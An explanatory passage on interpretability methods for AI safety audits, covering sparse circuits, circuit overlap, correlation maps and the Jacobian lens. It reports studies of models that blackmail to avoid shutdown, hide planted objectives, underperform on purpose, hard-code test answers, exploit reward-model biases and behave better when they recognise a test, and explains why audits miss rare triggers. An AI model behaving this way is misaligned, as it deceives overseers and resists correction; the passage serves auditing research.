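Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are easier to find. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

They tested 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer, when everything outside it was held at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model of similar ability. Removing the circuit and keeping everything else severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient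 by this standard.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 links. An early MLP has one neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model outputs. This explanation includes the attention step, which an attribution graph would freeze. Kamath and colleagues (2025) have since extended attribution graphs to attention, but Gao and colleagues note that the resulting circuits are usually not simple, because the computation is spread over many heads.

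Researchers used another circuit to predict a failure they had not yet seen. The model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A very long list should dilute this average and cause the model to treat a nested list as if it were not nested. The complete model failed in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Confirming a new prediction is stronger evidence for the circuit than reproducing the data used to find it, and an auditor would want predictions of this kind.

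Even so, Gao and colleagues state that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. Values with the same supposed meaning were interchangeable on some tasks but not on others. Early results suggested that letting the irrelevant parts vary naturally was a much harder test than holding them at their averages. Gao and colleagues defend using averages as a reasonable compromise, and argue that swapping activity between paired prompts, as the benchmark does, can be too lenient. In one task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the swap supplies the name from outside the circuit and the researcher doesn't learn how the model copies it.

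Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the best systems. In preliminary experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with layers that translate between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task.

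### The cost of a trace and of a map

Most of the computation for a trace goes into training the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre processor, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open-source library for this work, reports a smaller run for Llama-3.2-1B that took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 processor-hours.

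A correlation map takes far less computation than a transcoder. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so recording a 2-billion-parameter model's activity on a million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations. Training a transcoder for a model of that size takes 3.8 × 10²⁰, about 95,000 times as many. At the efficiency that Ameisen and colleagues assume, the map would take about eight seconds, and ablating 50 modules one at a time on 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens would take about 40 seconds.

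Researchers can reuse a trained transcoder on any number of prompts, and the compute needed for each graph depends mainly on how many features they trace back. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied the method to the image generator FLUX.1, allowing up to 1,000 backward passes per graph, which took about 40 minutes on one H100. Its roughly 150 graphs therefore needed at most about 100 H100-hours.

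People's time is harder to reduce. Mazur and colleagues inspected 50 to 100 nodes in each graph, or 7,500 to 15,000 in all. They also examined about 2,000 features while looking for something to trace. Gao and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted by hand, even though they had chosen simple tasks in models built to be readable. If tracing an ordinary model also took a day and one trace in four gave a satisfying account, an auditor would need four days, on average, to get one.

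Automation can shorten this process. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a pipeline that typically reduces a graph of 600 to 5,000 features to 200 to 700, then groups the remaining features by concept. It compares interventions on a group with interventions on random features from the same layers. Groups made by hand need the same control.

A module-level map also requires human work, mainly to choose the modules and design the controls, but the auditor does most of it once for the whole model. When tracing, the auditor has to repeat much of the work for each new prompt. In a few weeks, an auditor can therefore map every module and test the important ones by ablation, but can trace only a handful of behaviours, and must choose them before knowing whether the traces will succeed.

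## Where the coarse map and the circuit trace disagree

An auditor who has both a module-level map and some circuits will sometimes find that they conflict. The map may show two tasks relying on the same modules although their circuits have few links in common, or it may lack a link that turns out to matter. Neither is always the one to trust. Three causes account for many of these conflicts, and each has its own sign and its own check:

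| Cause | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks use the same parts through different links | The tasks' circuits have many parts in common but few links | Run each circuit on the other task, keeping only its own links |
| Two parts have the same activity but different effects | The parts respond to the same text but feed different later parts | Suppress each part alone, on prompts where its later links suggest it should matter |
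| A link operates only on rare inputs | The weights between two parts are large, but their correlation is close to zero | Force one part to be active, or add suspected triggers to the text, and measure again |

Shared inputs and cancelling paths can also make a correlation map conflict with a trace, and path patching exposes both.

### The same parts with different links

Suppose a network has four modules, A, B, C and D, in that order. One task uses the links A→B, B→C and C→D, and another uses A→C, A→D and B→D. The two circuits share no links, but both include all four modules, so a list of the modules each task needs would be the same for both.

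Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, measured this kind of overlap in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Some tasks tested formal skills, which concern the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and others tested functional skills, which use language to do something, such as tracking which object is in which box. For each task, they ranked the links between heads and MLP blocks by estimated effect and kept the smallest top-ranked set that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

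If the models had a single module for language, the formal tasks should have overlapped a great deal with one another and very little with the functional tasks. The median overlap, computed with the same formula Han and colleagues used, was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task.

An overlap of 0.15 means that two circuits of 1,000 links each share about 260, and 0.11 means they share about 200. If each circuit held 2% of the model's links, two random circuits would share only about 20. The overlaps are therefore well above chance, but they give little evidence of separate domains. Differences in circuit size also limit the overlap. The circuit for verb agreement held 0.71% of the links on average and the circuit for object colours 3.00%, so their overlap could not exceed 0.24 even if the larger circuit contained all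 of the smaller one.

Han and colleagues compared neurons instead of links and found that tasks fall into clear domains, with an overlap of 0.13 within domains and 0.03 across them. The two studies nearly agree about tasks in the same domain but disagree about tasks in different domains, where links overlap almost four times as much as neurons.

### Links or neurons, thresholds, and ability

One explanation is that heads and MLP blocks are too large to separate tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks and five models. For each task, they found one circuit of heads and MLP blocks and another of MLP neurons. Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points. The circuits of heads and blocks overlapped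 heavily, even between tasks as different as addition and school science questions.

A link between two MLP blocks carries everything the earlier block adds, so it has the same problem as the blocks themselves. Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit included every MLP block, and that links between these blocks made up most of what all the circuits had in common. Removing everything common to all the circuits shrank them by half or more but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10, so these shared parts account for little of the overlap.

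They also repeated the analysis with neurons and still found low overlap among formal tasks. But their "neurons" were entries in the outputs of heads and MLP blocks, and each entry mixes contributions from many hidden neurons. Han and colleagues used the hidden neurons themselves, so two "neuron-level" studies can use quite different units.

The threshold has a clearer effect. Han and colleagues recomputed their overlaps with different numbers of neurons per task:

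| Share of neurons kept for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

The last row is close to the 15% and 11% that Hanna and colleagues found for links. The match may be partly a coincidence, since 5% of neurons is not equivalent to any particular share of links. But there is good reason to expect a similar result, because a circuit that must preserve 85% of performance has to include general machinery that many tasks need. Han and colleagues kept only the most important neurons and did not require them to be enough for the task.

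Differences in ability explain less. Hanna and colleagues used smaller models than Han and colleagues, but these models all scored at least 86% on every formal task, so they had the relevant ability, unlike GPT-2 on the reasoning tasks. Ability could matter more for the functional tasks, where one model tracked objects correctly only 42% of the time.

The choice of tasks probably also contributes to the disagreement. Three of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks tested the same rule, agreement between words such as "this" or "these" and a noun. Hanna and colleagues' formal tasks had less in common, and their functional group combined recalling facts with comparing numbers. Running both analyses on the same models and tasks would separate these explanations. Until someone does, the threshold and the size of the units seem the most likely causes, and an auditor should distrust any claim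 about modularity that is based on only one threshold or one unit size.

### Different links that do the same work

Low overlap may also mean that the search for circuits is unstable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) collected 330 circuits for one task (comparing years) in the smallest GPT-2, using varied search settings. Of the model's 32,491 links, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different prompt templates for one task activate distinct circuits, and recommends searching for each template's circuit separately.

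*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of the same task, so the realistic upper limit for overlap is well below 1. An overlap of 0.15 between two formal tasks is still low by that standard, but less so than when compared with a maximum of 1.

Comparing circuits from different search methods is even less reliable. Li and Subramani used two methods to find circuits of heads and blocks for the same task, and the results had an overlap of only 0.23. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. An auditor who used a different method for each task could mistake a difference between methods for a difference between tasks.

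*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that circuits for different tasks had far more parts (attention heads and MLP blocks) in common than links, and concluded that the tasks reuse the same parts through partly different links. This is probably right, but some of the gap is inevitable when a model has few parts. The smallest GPT-2 has only 156, so two circuits with several hundred links each will share many of them whatever the circuits do.

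A transfer test compares what circuits do, rather than which links they contain, by measuring how faithfully a circuit found for one task reproduces the model's performance on another. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used one in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* to check whether five small Pythia models copy common and rare words by different mechanisms. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of words, which is what an induction circuit does.

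The study found 75 circuits using words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control. The circuits for different bands had different links, and those for rare words were larger. But links found in only one band's circuits also helped on the other bands, so comparing links alone would wrongly suggest that the models treat rare words separately. In the four larger models, a core of links common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

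The transfer test might have been too weak to detect a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt. After another, it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two rules, and the same analysis detected the difference in both links and function. On the copying task, the test could still have missed an advantage of less than about one to three percentage points of accuracy.

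Many studies keep every outgoing link of each part in a circuit, including links that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It would also hide cases where two tasks use the same parts through different links, so it is the wrong way to settle a disagreement between the coarse map and the circuit trace.

Different circuits do not always have the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied reasonable choices such as the ablation method, the score and the random seed, and found that the resulting circuits agreed in function barely more than expected by chance, although they were still more stable than random circuits of the same size. An auditor therefore has to run the transfer test each time, rather than assume that two circuits do or do not share a function.

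For language, the transfer test in Hanna and colleagues' study gave a median faithfulness of 0.11 from one formal task to another and 0.14 from one functional task to another, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between the two kinds. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks ended up in one group. The models seem to separate the two kinds of skill, but a circuit that recovers a median of only 11% of performance on another formal task is hardly a general language module.

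### Arithmetic and language

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, designed their tasks to rule out similar wording as an explanation. They gave five models the same sums in numerals and in words, and also had them spell out a sum such as "2 * 1 + 3" without calculating it. The circuits for sums in numerals and in words overlapped relatively strongly despite their different vocabulary. The circuits for calculating and spelling out overlapped much less, even though both tasks used the same expressions.

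These are the transfer scores for four of the tasks in Qwen3-8B, with circuits made of the top 2.5% of links. An example of naming a category is continuing "roses, and other" with "flowers".

| Circuit found for | Sums in numerals | Sums in words | Verb agreement | Naming a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in numerals | 0.60 | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
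| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Naming a category | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language use largely separate circuits. The top right of the table strongly supports this, since the arithmetic circuits are useless for verb agreement. The bottom left is less clear, because the verb-agreement circuit recovers 0.24 on sums in numerals, 40% of what the arithmetic circuit recovers. In Gemma-2-2B it recovers only 0.02, so the separation is cleaner in some models than in others.

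The result also depends on circuit size. With the top 2.5% of links, the circuit for spelling out a sum scored 0.48 at calculating it. The spelling circuits transferred less well when the researchers used the smallest circuit that preserved 85% of performance on its own task. They suggest that the fixed size had included links that spelling didn't need. The broad division between arithmetic and language held whether they used the top 2.5% of links, the top 5% or the smallest sufficient circuits.

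Low overlap between two circuits does not establish that they are independent, because a few important links may support several tasks. For example, two circuits of 1,000 links each might have only 20 in common, but if both tasks depend mainly on those 20, damaging them would disable both.

### The same activity with different effects

A map based on activity treats two parts of a network as equivalent if they respond to the same text, but later parts may use them differently. Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that look almost identical in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a collection of preliminary results. Both features are active on the word "green", directly promote green-related tokens, and lie at similar depths in the model. Both were active when the researchers asked for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing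 the other changed nothing.

The two features had different effects because they feed different later features. The one that mattered feeds features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", while the other feeds features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. So the researchers asked the model for the code for green. Suppressing the second feature, which had made no difference before, changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

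That test shows why one ablation with no effect is not enough to call a part irrelevant. The colour-code feature has a function, but the question about grass did not use it. A correlation map would probably put both features in one module, and an auditor who ablated that module on the grass question would attribute the effect to both features when only one caused it.

To find out whether later links help in general, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, and scored the position of the right one as

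(rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A score of 0 is perfect, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same texts, plus tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| The same texts, plus its strongest later links | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Without the later links, the rankings were barely better than guessing. Their score of 0.446 puts the right feature in position 2.8 on average in a group of five, compared with position 3 for guessing. Adding the links improves the score to 0.355, or position 2.4. The links clearly add information, but the improvement is modest and ten groups is a small sample. They are useful for deciding what to ablate first, but the ablation is still necessary.

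*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) similarly distinguishes features that mainly analyse the input from those that mainly affect the output. It also proposes a way to find features that work for steering, which means adding to or suppressing a feature to change what the model does.

The same problem arose in a safety test. Claude Haiku 4.5 played an assistant that was about to be shut down and had compromising information about the person responsible. The model usually recognises this scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Anthropic had found several desperation features with similar descriptions. Only one fed later features that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others fed features for discussing it. That feature was also the only one of them that made the model resort to blackmail when artificially activated.

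This prediction about the effect of a change was correct, and it is useful for choosing what to monitor. The result shows that the feature can produce blackmail when a researcher forces it to be active, but not that it would cause blackmail in ordinary use, since the unmodified model generally refused. To test that, researchers would need cases where a model resorts to blackmail without any intervention, so they could suppress the feature and see whether the behaviour stops.

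### Rare behaviour lost in the average

The ranking of later links in Anthropic's study gives more weight to features that are often active together, so a link that matters only on rare inputs ranks lower. A correlation map has the same weakness, and it can be severe.

Suppose modules A and B are independent on ordinary text, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. On one input in 1,000, a trigger raises both by 5 standard deviations. If p is the share of inputs with the trigger and d is the size of the shift, the trigger gives the modules a covariance of

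p(1 − p)d² = 0.001 × 0.999 × 25 = 0.025

and raises each variance to 1.025. Their overall correlation is therefore 0.025 / 1.025, or about 0.0244.

With 10,000 inputs, the standard error is 0.01, so this correlation is 2.44 standard errors from zero. An unrelated pair of modules would have a correlation at least that far from zero about 1.47% of the time. A map of 1,000 modules has 499,500 pairs, so if all of them were unrelated, about 7,300 would have a correlation at least this strong by chance.

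More text solves only part of the problem. With 38,000 inputs, we would expect only about one pair of unrelated modules to correlate this strongly by chance. But real modules are rarely unrelated, and this pair would probably still rank below thousands of weak, genuine links that have nothing to do with the trigger. If the trigger occurred once in a million inputs, the correlation would be 0.000025, and it would take about 36 billion inputs to bring the expected number of chance pairs that strong down to one.

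Looking for joint extremes works much better here than averaging. Both modules would exceed 4 standard deviations on about 7 of the 10 triggering inputs expected among 10,000. If activity followed a normal distribution, an unrelated pair would do so about once in a billion inputs. Real activity has more extreme values than a normal distribution, so there would be more false alarms, but an auditor can record these events while drawing the map with almost no extra work.

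A circuit trace would also miss the link unless the auditor happened to trace a triggering prompt, and twenty random prompts have a 2% chance of including one. But a trace of that prompt could show the link clearly, because it does not average over the other 999 prompts.

If A drives B, the structural link between them is in the weights whether or not the trigger appears. The weights can also suggest what the trigger is. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares a feature's input direction with the model's representation of each token to find tokens likely to activate it. This comparison is less likely to reveal a trigger that is a combination of words or depends on several layers of processing. The paper also calculates how the feature changes an attention head's query, an effect that a list of associated words would miss.

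Large weights alone are weak evidence, but the auditor can test a suspicious link by raising A by 5 standard deviations on ordinary prompts and recording whether B or the model's answer changes. Activating the desperation feature was a test of this kind, and it revealed a behaviour the model did not ordinarily show. If B doesn't change, the auditor still has to find the trigger, because it may act on A and B separately.

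Adding suspected triggers to the text makes that search easier. If half of the inputs contained the right trigger, the correlation between A and B would rise from 0.024 to 0.86. If all of them contained it, the correlation would fall to zero, because A and B vary independently around their raised levels.

### Where the coarse map does better

Some behaviours have no small circuit to find. Suppose a change of tone raises the activity of each of a module's 10,000 neurons by 0.05 standard deviations. No single neuron would stand out, and a trace cut down to a few dozen nodes would omit nearly all of them. If the neurons vary independently, the standard deviation of their average is a hundredth of a single neuron's, so the module's average activity rises by 5 standard deviations. Even slight correlation between neurons removes most of this advantage. If each pair has a correlation of 0.01, the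 standard deviation of the average is about a tenth of a single neuron's, and the rise is only half a standard deviation. The auditor would then have to average over many prompts as well.

Coarse units also recur more reliably from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani found a circuit for each prompt and measured what share of its parts appeared in the circuits for at least half of the task's prompts. The median was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks but 3.9% for neurons. Features in Gemma-2-2B scored only slightly higher than neurons. A list of heads and blocks from one set of prompts is therefore likely to apply to the next set, while a list of neurons may not.

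The reliable parts are mostly ones that many tasks use. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Removing the parts that two tasks shared generally did more damage than removing the parts that only one of them used, except for addition. A coarse map is therefore better at predicting which changes would harm a model broadly than which would remove one ability.

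The coarse map is also useful for comparing whole models. Comparing two models' circuit traces requires a great deal of matching, because their features come from separately trained dictionaries and have no natural correspondence. *FNF* (2026) instead uses the groups of neurons found by independent component analysis as a fingerprint, and reports that each family of models has its own characteristic groups and patterns of activity.

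Researchers can compare how models organise tasks instead of matching their parts. Han and colleagues measured the neuron overlap between every two tasks in each of their six models. If one model has more overlap between addition and logic than between addition and grammar, another model usually does too. On average, two models agreed on about 85% of such comparisons (a Kendall correlation of 0.70).

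Kisako and colleagues made a similar comparison by grouping each model's tasks according to transfer scores, which measure how well one task's circuit performs another task. The groupings in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B were almost the same, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. Those in Llama-3.1-8B differed more, correlating at 0.45 to 0.59 with those in the other four models. Neither the developer nor the number of parameters explained which models had similar groupings.

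## Using maps of either kind in a safety audit

An auditor can seldom study all of a model, so it helps to decide which question to answer before choosing a map. Five questions come up often:

| Question | Most useful tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look first | Module-level map of ablation effects | Misses backups and small groups of neurons |
| What changed between two versions | Module-level maps of both versions on the same text | Shows where they differ more than what the difference does |
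| Whether a known bad behaviour is active now | Probe or feature, placed with help from a map | False alarms, and new forms of the behaviour |
| What causes it | Circuit trace, confirmed by intervention | Covers few prompts, and many traces fail |
| Whether any hidden bad behaviour exists | Neither map | No map covers every input |

Coverage matters more than detail when an auditor is deciding where to look first. They can ablate every module in turn and study the ones that matter most. A correlation map can set the order of the ablations but can't replace them.

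Coarse maps also suit the second question if both versions come from the same base model, because their modules line up. The auditor should compare activity and ablation effects as well as correlations, since the correlation maps of Pythia models stayed recognisable through thousands of further training steps. Activity can also suggest what the new training was about. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Minder and colleagues in which a language model agent compared a model's activity before and after fine-tuning, and inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than prompting alone allowed. However, narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces, so the subject of ordinary training could be harder to identify from activity.

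An auditor needs a measurement on each input to detect a known behaviour as it happens. An averaged map can only suggest which layer to monitor. Finding the cause of the behaviour requires a circuit trace, which takes so much work that it makes sense only for behaviours the auditor can already reproduce.

### Why a clean map cannot rule out hidden behaviour

A module-level map reflects only the auditor's sample of text, and averaging over that sample can hide the effect of a rare trigger. A circuit trace covers only the prompts the auditor chose. The weights contain the triggered behaviour even when nothing triggers it, but the auditor would have to recognise it among billions of numbers without knowing what it looks like.

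Testing more prompts can limit how common the behaviour is. If it occurs on a share p of prompts, the chance that n independent prompts all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs on 0.1% of prompts, there is a 5% chance that 3,000 prompts will produce no cases of it. A clean result therefore supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the behaviour occurs on fewer than one prompt in 1,000. If the auditor's detector catches only half of the cases, the limit doubles to one in 500. A model that answers a million prompts a day could stay within the one-in-1,000 limit and still misbehave almost 1,000 times a day.

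The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the sample. Someone who plants a behaviour behind a secret password will choose a password that ordinary text doesn't contain. A model that recognises tests may behave better in the audit than in use.

### Auditing exercises with planted behaviours

Researchers can measure how much an audit misses by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models give such recipes higher scores. It also hid this objective from users. Three of four teams discovered the objective. In an exercise by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only send prompts and read answers failed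 to identify models that were underperforming on purpose. Four teams are too few to rank auditing tools, and a team can't repeat an exercise once it knows the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

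The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, using prompts from a second AI model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, using prompts from a second AI model | 53.2% |
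| Continuing an answer from chosen first words, using prompts from a second AI model | 51.6% |
| Conversation summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's activity. They helped only when a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for them. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, the tools gave success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than ordinary chat.

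Tools that use the model's activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% among models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For one such model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with features from a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with raw text completion. With the stronger training against confession, tools that use activity did slightly worse on average than ordinary chat.

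Even when the agent found relevant evidence, it often missed what was wrong with the model. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to tests. The agent saw features related to competitive programming, but it then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. More capable agents may use the same evidence better.

The benchmark did not include a module-level map or an attribution graph, so its results don't show which is more useful. They do give a reason to start with varied prompts. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the results also don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

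These success rates indicate how little a clean audit proves. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit would find it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is

0.10 × 0.42 / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) = 4.5%

The average success rate across tools was 22.2% for the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. At that rate, the chance falls only from 10% to 8.0%.

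### A map built from average effects

Most large-scale maps in this field use correlations. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built one from estimated causal effects, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They call the method the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they computed

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t) ]

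Here h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final(t′) is the final stream at the same or a later position t′. The derivative measures how much h_final(t′) changes when h_ℓ(t) changes slightly. E is the average over positions and 1,000 texts.

The model has a fixed matrix that turns the final stream into a score for every token. Multiplying this matrix by J_ℓ gives one direction in layer ℓ for each token. To use the lens on a prompt, the researcher compares the current activity with these directions and ranks the tokens. The top-ranked tokens are those that this activity tends to make the model output, immediately or later.

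Averaging across texts separates a general tendency from an effect specific to one text. Suppose a small increase along some direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.5 in each of ten texts, and raises the score for "eight" by 3 in one text and not at all in the other nine. The averages are 0.5 for "spider" and 0.3 for "eight", so the lens associates the direction more strongly with "spider".

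The result is a map of effective links from each layer to the output. The links are averages, as in a module-level map, but the researcher applies them to the activity on a particular prompt, so the lens can distinguish between inputs. Its two familiar weaknesses are that it uses a linear estimate, like attribution patching, and that an effect that occurs only in rare texts adds very little to the average.

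### Three bands of layers and a shared workspace

Gurnee and colleagues divide the layers into three bands, which they call sensory, workspace and motor. In the sensory band, roughly the first 38% of the layers, the lens produces mostly noise. In the workspace band, from there to about 92%, it often gives concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as "spider" for "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the motor band, the last few layers, it mostly gives the next token.

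One experiment tested the first boundary without using the lens. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input representations of two countries in a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activity shifted gradually as they changed the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it settled close to the pattern for one country or the other. The boundary is therefore probably real, though earlier layers might contain concepts that the lens can't pick up.

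Within the middle band, about 25 of the lens's directions are typically active at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of these directions the J-space and compare it to a global workspace, which in neuroscientific theory is a limited-capacity channel through which many specialised brain processes share information.

The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activity, but it has unusually broad connections. When single directions were fed into the next MLP, the lens's directions produced outputs up to about 10 times as large as random ones did. Directions that single neurons add to the stream showed no such increase. In some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary patterns, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers.

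Certain attention heads also copy J-space content from one position to another. Ablating the 1% of heads in the middle band that did this most changed the model's top next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. But when researchers added a concept to the model's activity and asked the model what it noticed, the same ablation reduced how often it named the concept from 54% to 9%. Ablating random heads did not lower this rate.

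The J-space is a set of directions spread over the same entries of the residual stream as everything else, so a map that assigns each neuron to one module can't represent it as a module, however the analyst draws the boundaries.

### What fails when the workspace is suppressed

To test which of the model's abilities depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to produce, so that the removal would affect its reasoning more than its choice of output.

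With the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions that need two steps of recall fell almost to zero. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Multiple-choice exams, judging sentiment and extracting answers from a passage were nearly unaffected. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning.

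Replacing one concept with another gave more specific results. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the web-spinning prompt changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. In a broader test of 192 swaps, the success rate was 40%. Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 cases, while swaps between number words failed in all 48.

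The J-space also had far more influence than its size would suggest. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues divided the model's representation of the middle step into a part inside the J-space, typically 10% to 15% of the variance, and a part outside it. Swapping the small part gave the predicted answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the large part. When they swapped the large part while holding the J-space fixed, the success rate fell to 6%. A map that ranks parts by activity would rank the less important part higher here.

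In another experiment, the model was given a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" was replaced with "French" in the J-space. The model said the passage was in French, and named a French author when asked for one who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" in every case, including the continuation task, where the word had no effect on the output. An auditor who sees a worrying word therefore still has to test whether the model is using it.

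### The lens on models that misbehave

Claude Sonnet 4.5, like Haiku 4.5, often recognises the blackmail scenario as a test, which makes its good behaviour hard to interpret. The lens showed "leverage", "threat", "fake" and "fictional" as the model processed the emails about an executive's affair and the planned shutdown. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues then ablated the directions for "fake", "fictional" and other words that suggest a test. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

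This is good evidence that awareness of the test had suppressed some bad behaviour. The model still refused in 93% of the runs, often on ethical grounds, so awareness of the test was not the only reason for its restraint. An auditor who repeats the experiment should also ablate an equal number of unrelated words to check whether the damage itself makes the model less careful.

The researchers also examined two models with known bad training. One, made by MacDiarmid and colleagues, had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its answers, but hardly ever showed them in a baseline model.

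The signal was already substantial after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before it had practised cheating in coding tasks. Practising cheating strengthened the signal, and later safety training only partly reduced it. Some of the signal may therefore reflect what the documents were about rather than an intention to cheat. The lens showed nothing on prompts unrelated to coding, so the choice of prompts mattered even for a model with a strong signal.

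The other was the model from Marks and colleagues' exercise. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared in a baseline model. Neither word appeared with the logit lens, a simpler method that applies the final scoring matrix directly to earlier layers. But the researchers knew which words to count because they knew the objective. An auditor who didn't know it would have had to notice them in a list of mostly words like "assistant" and "chat".

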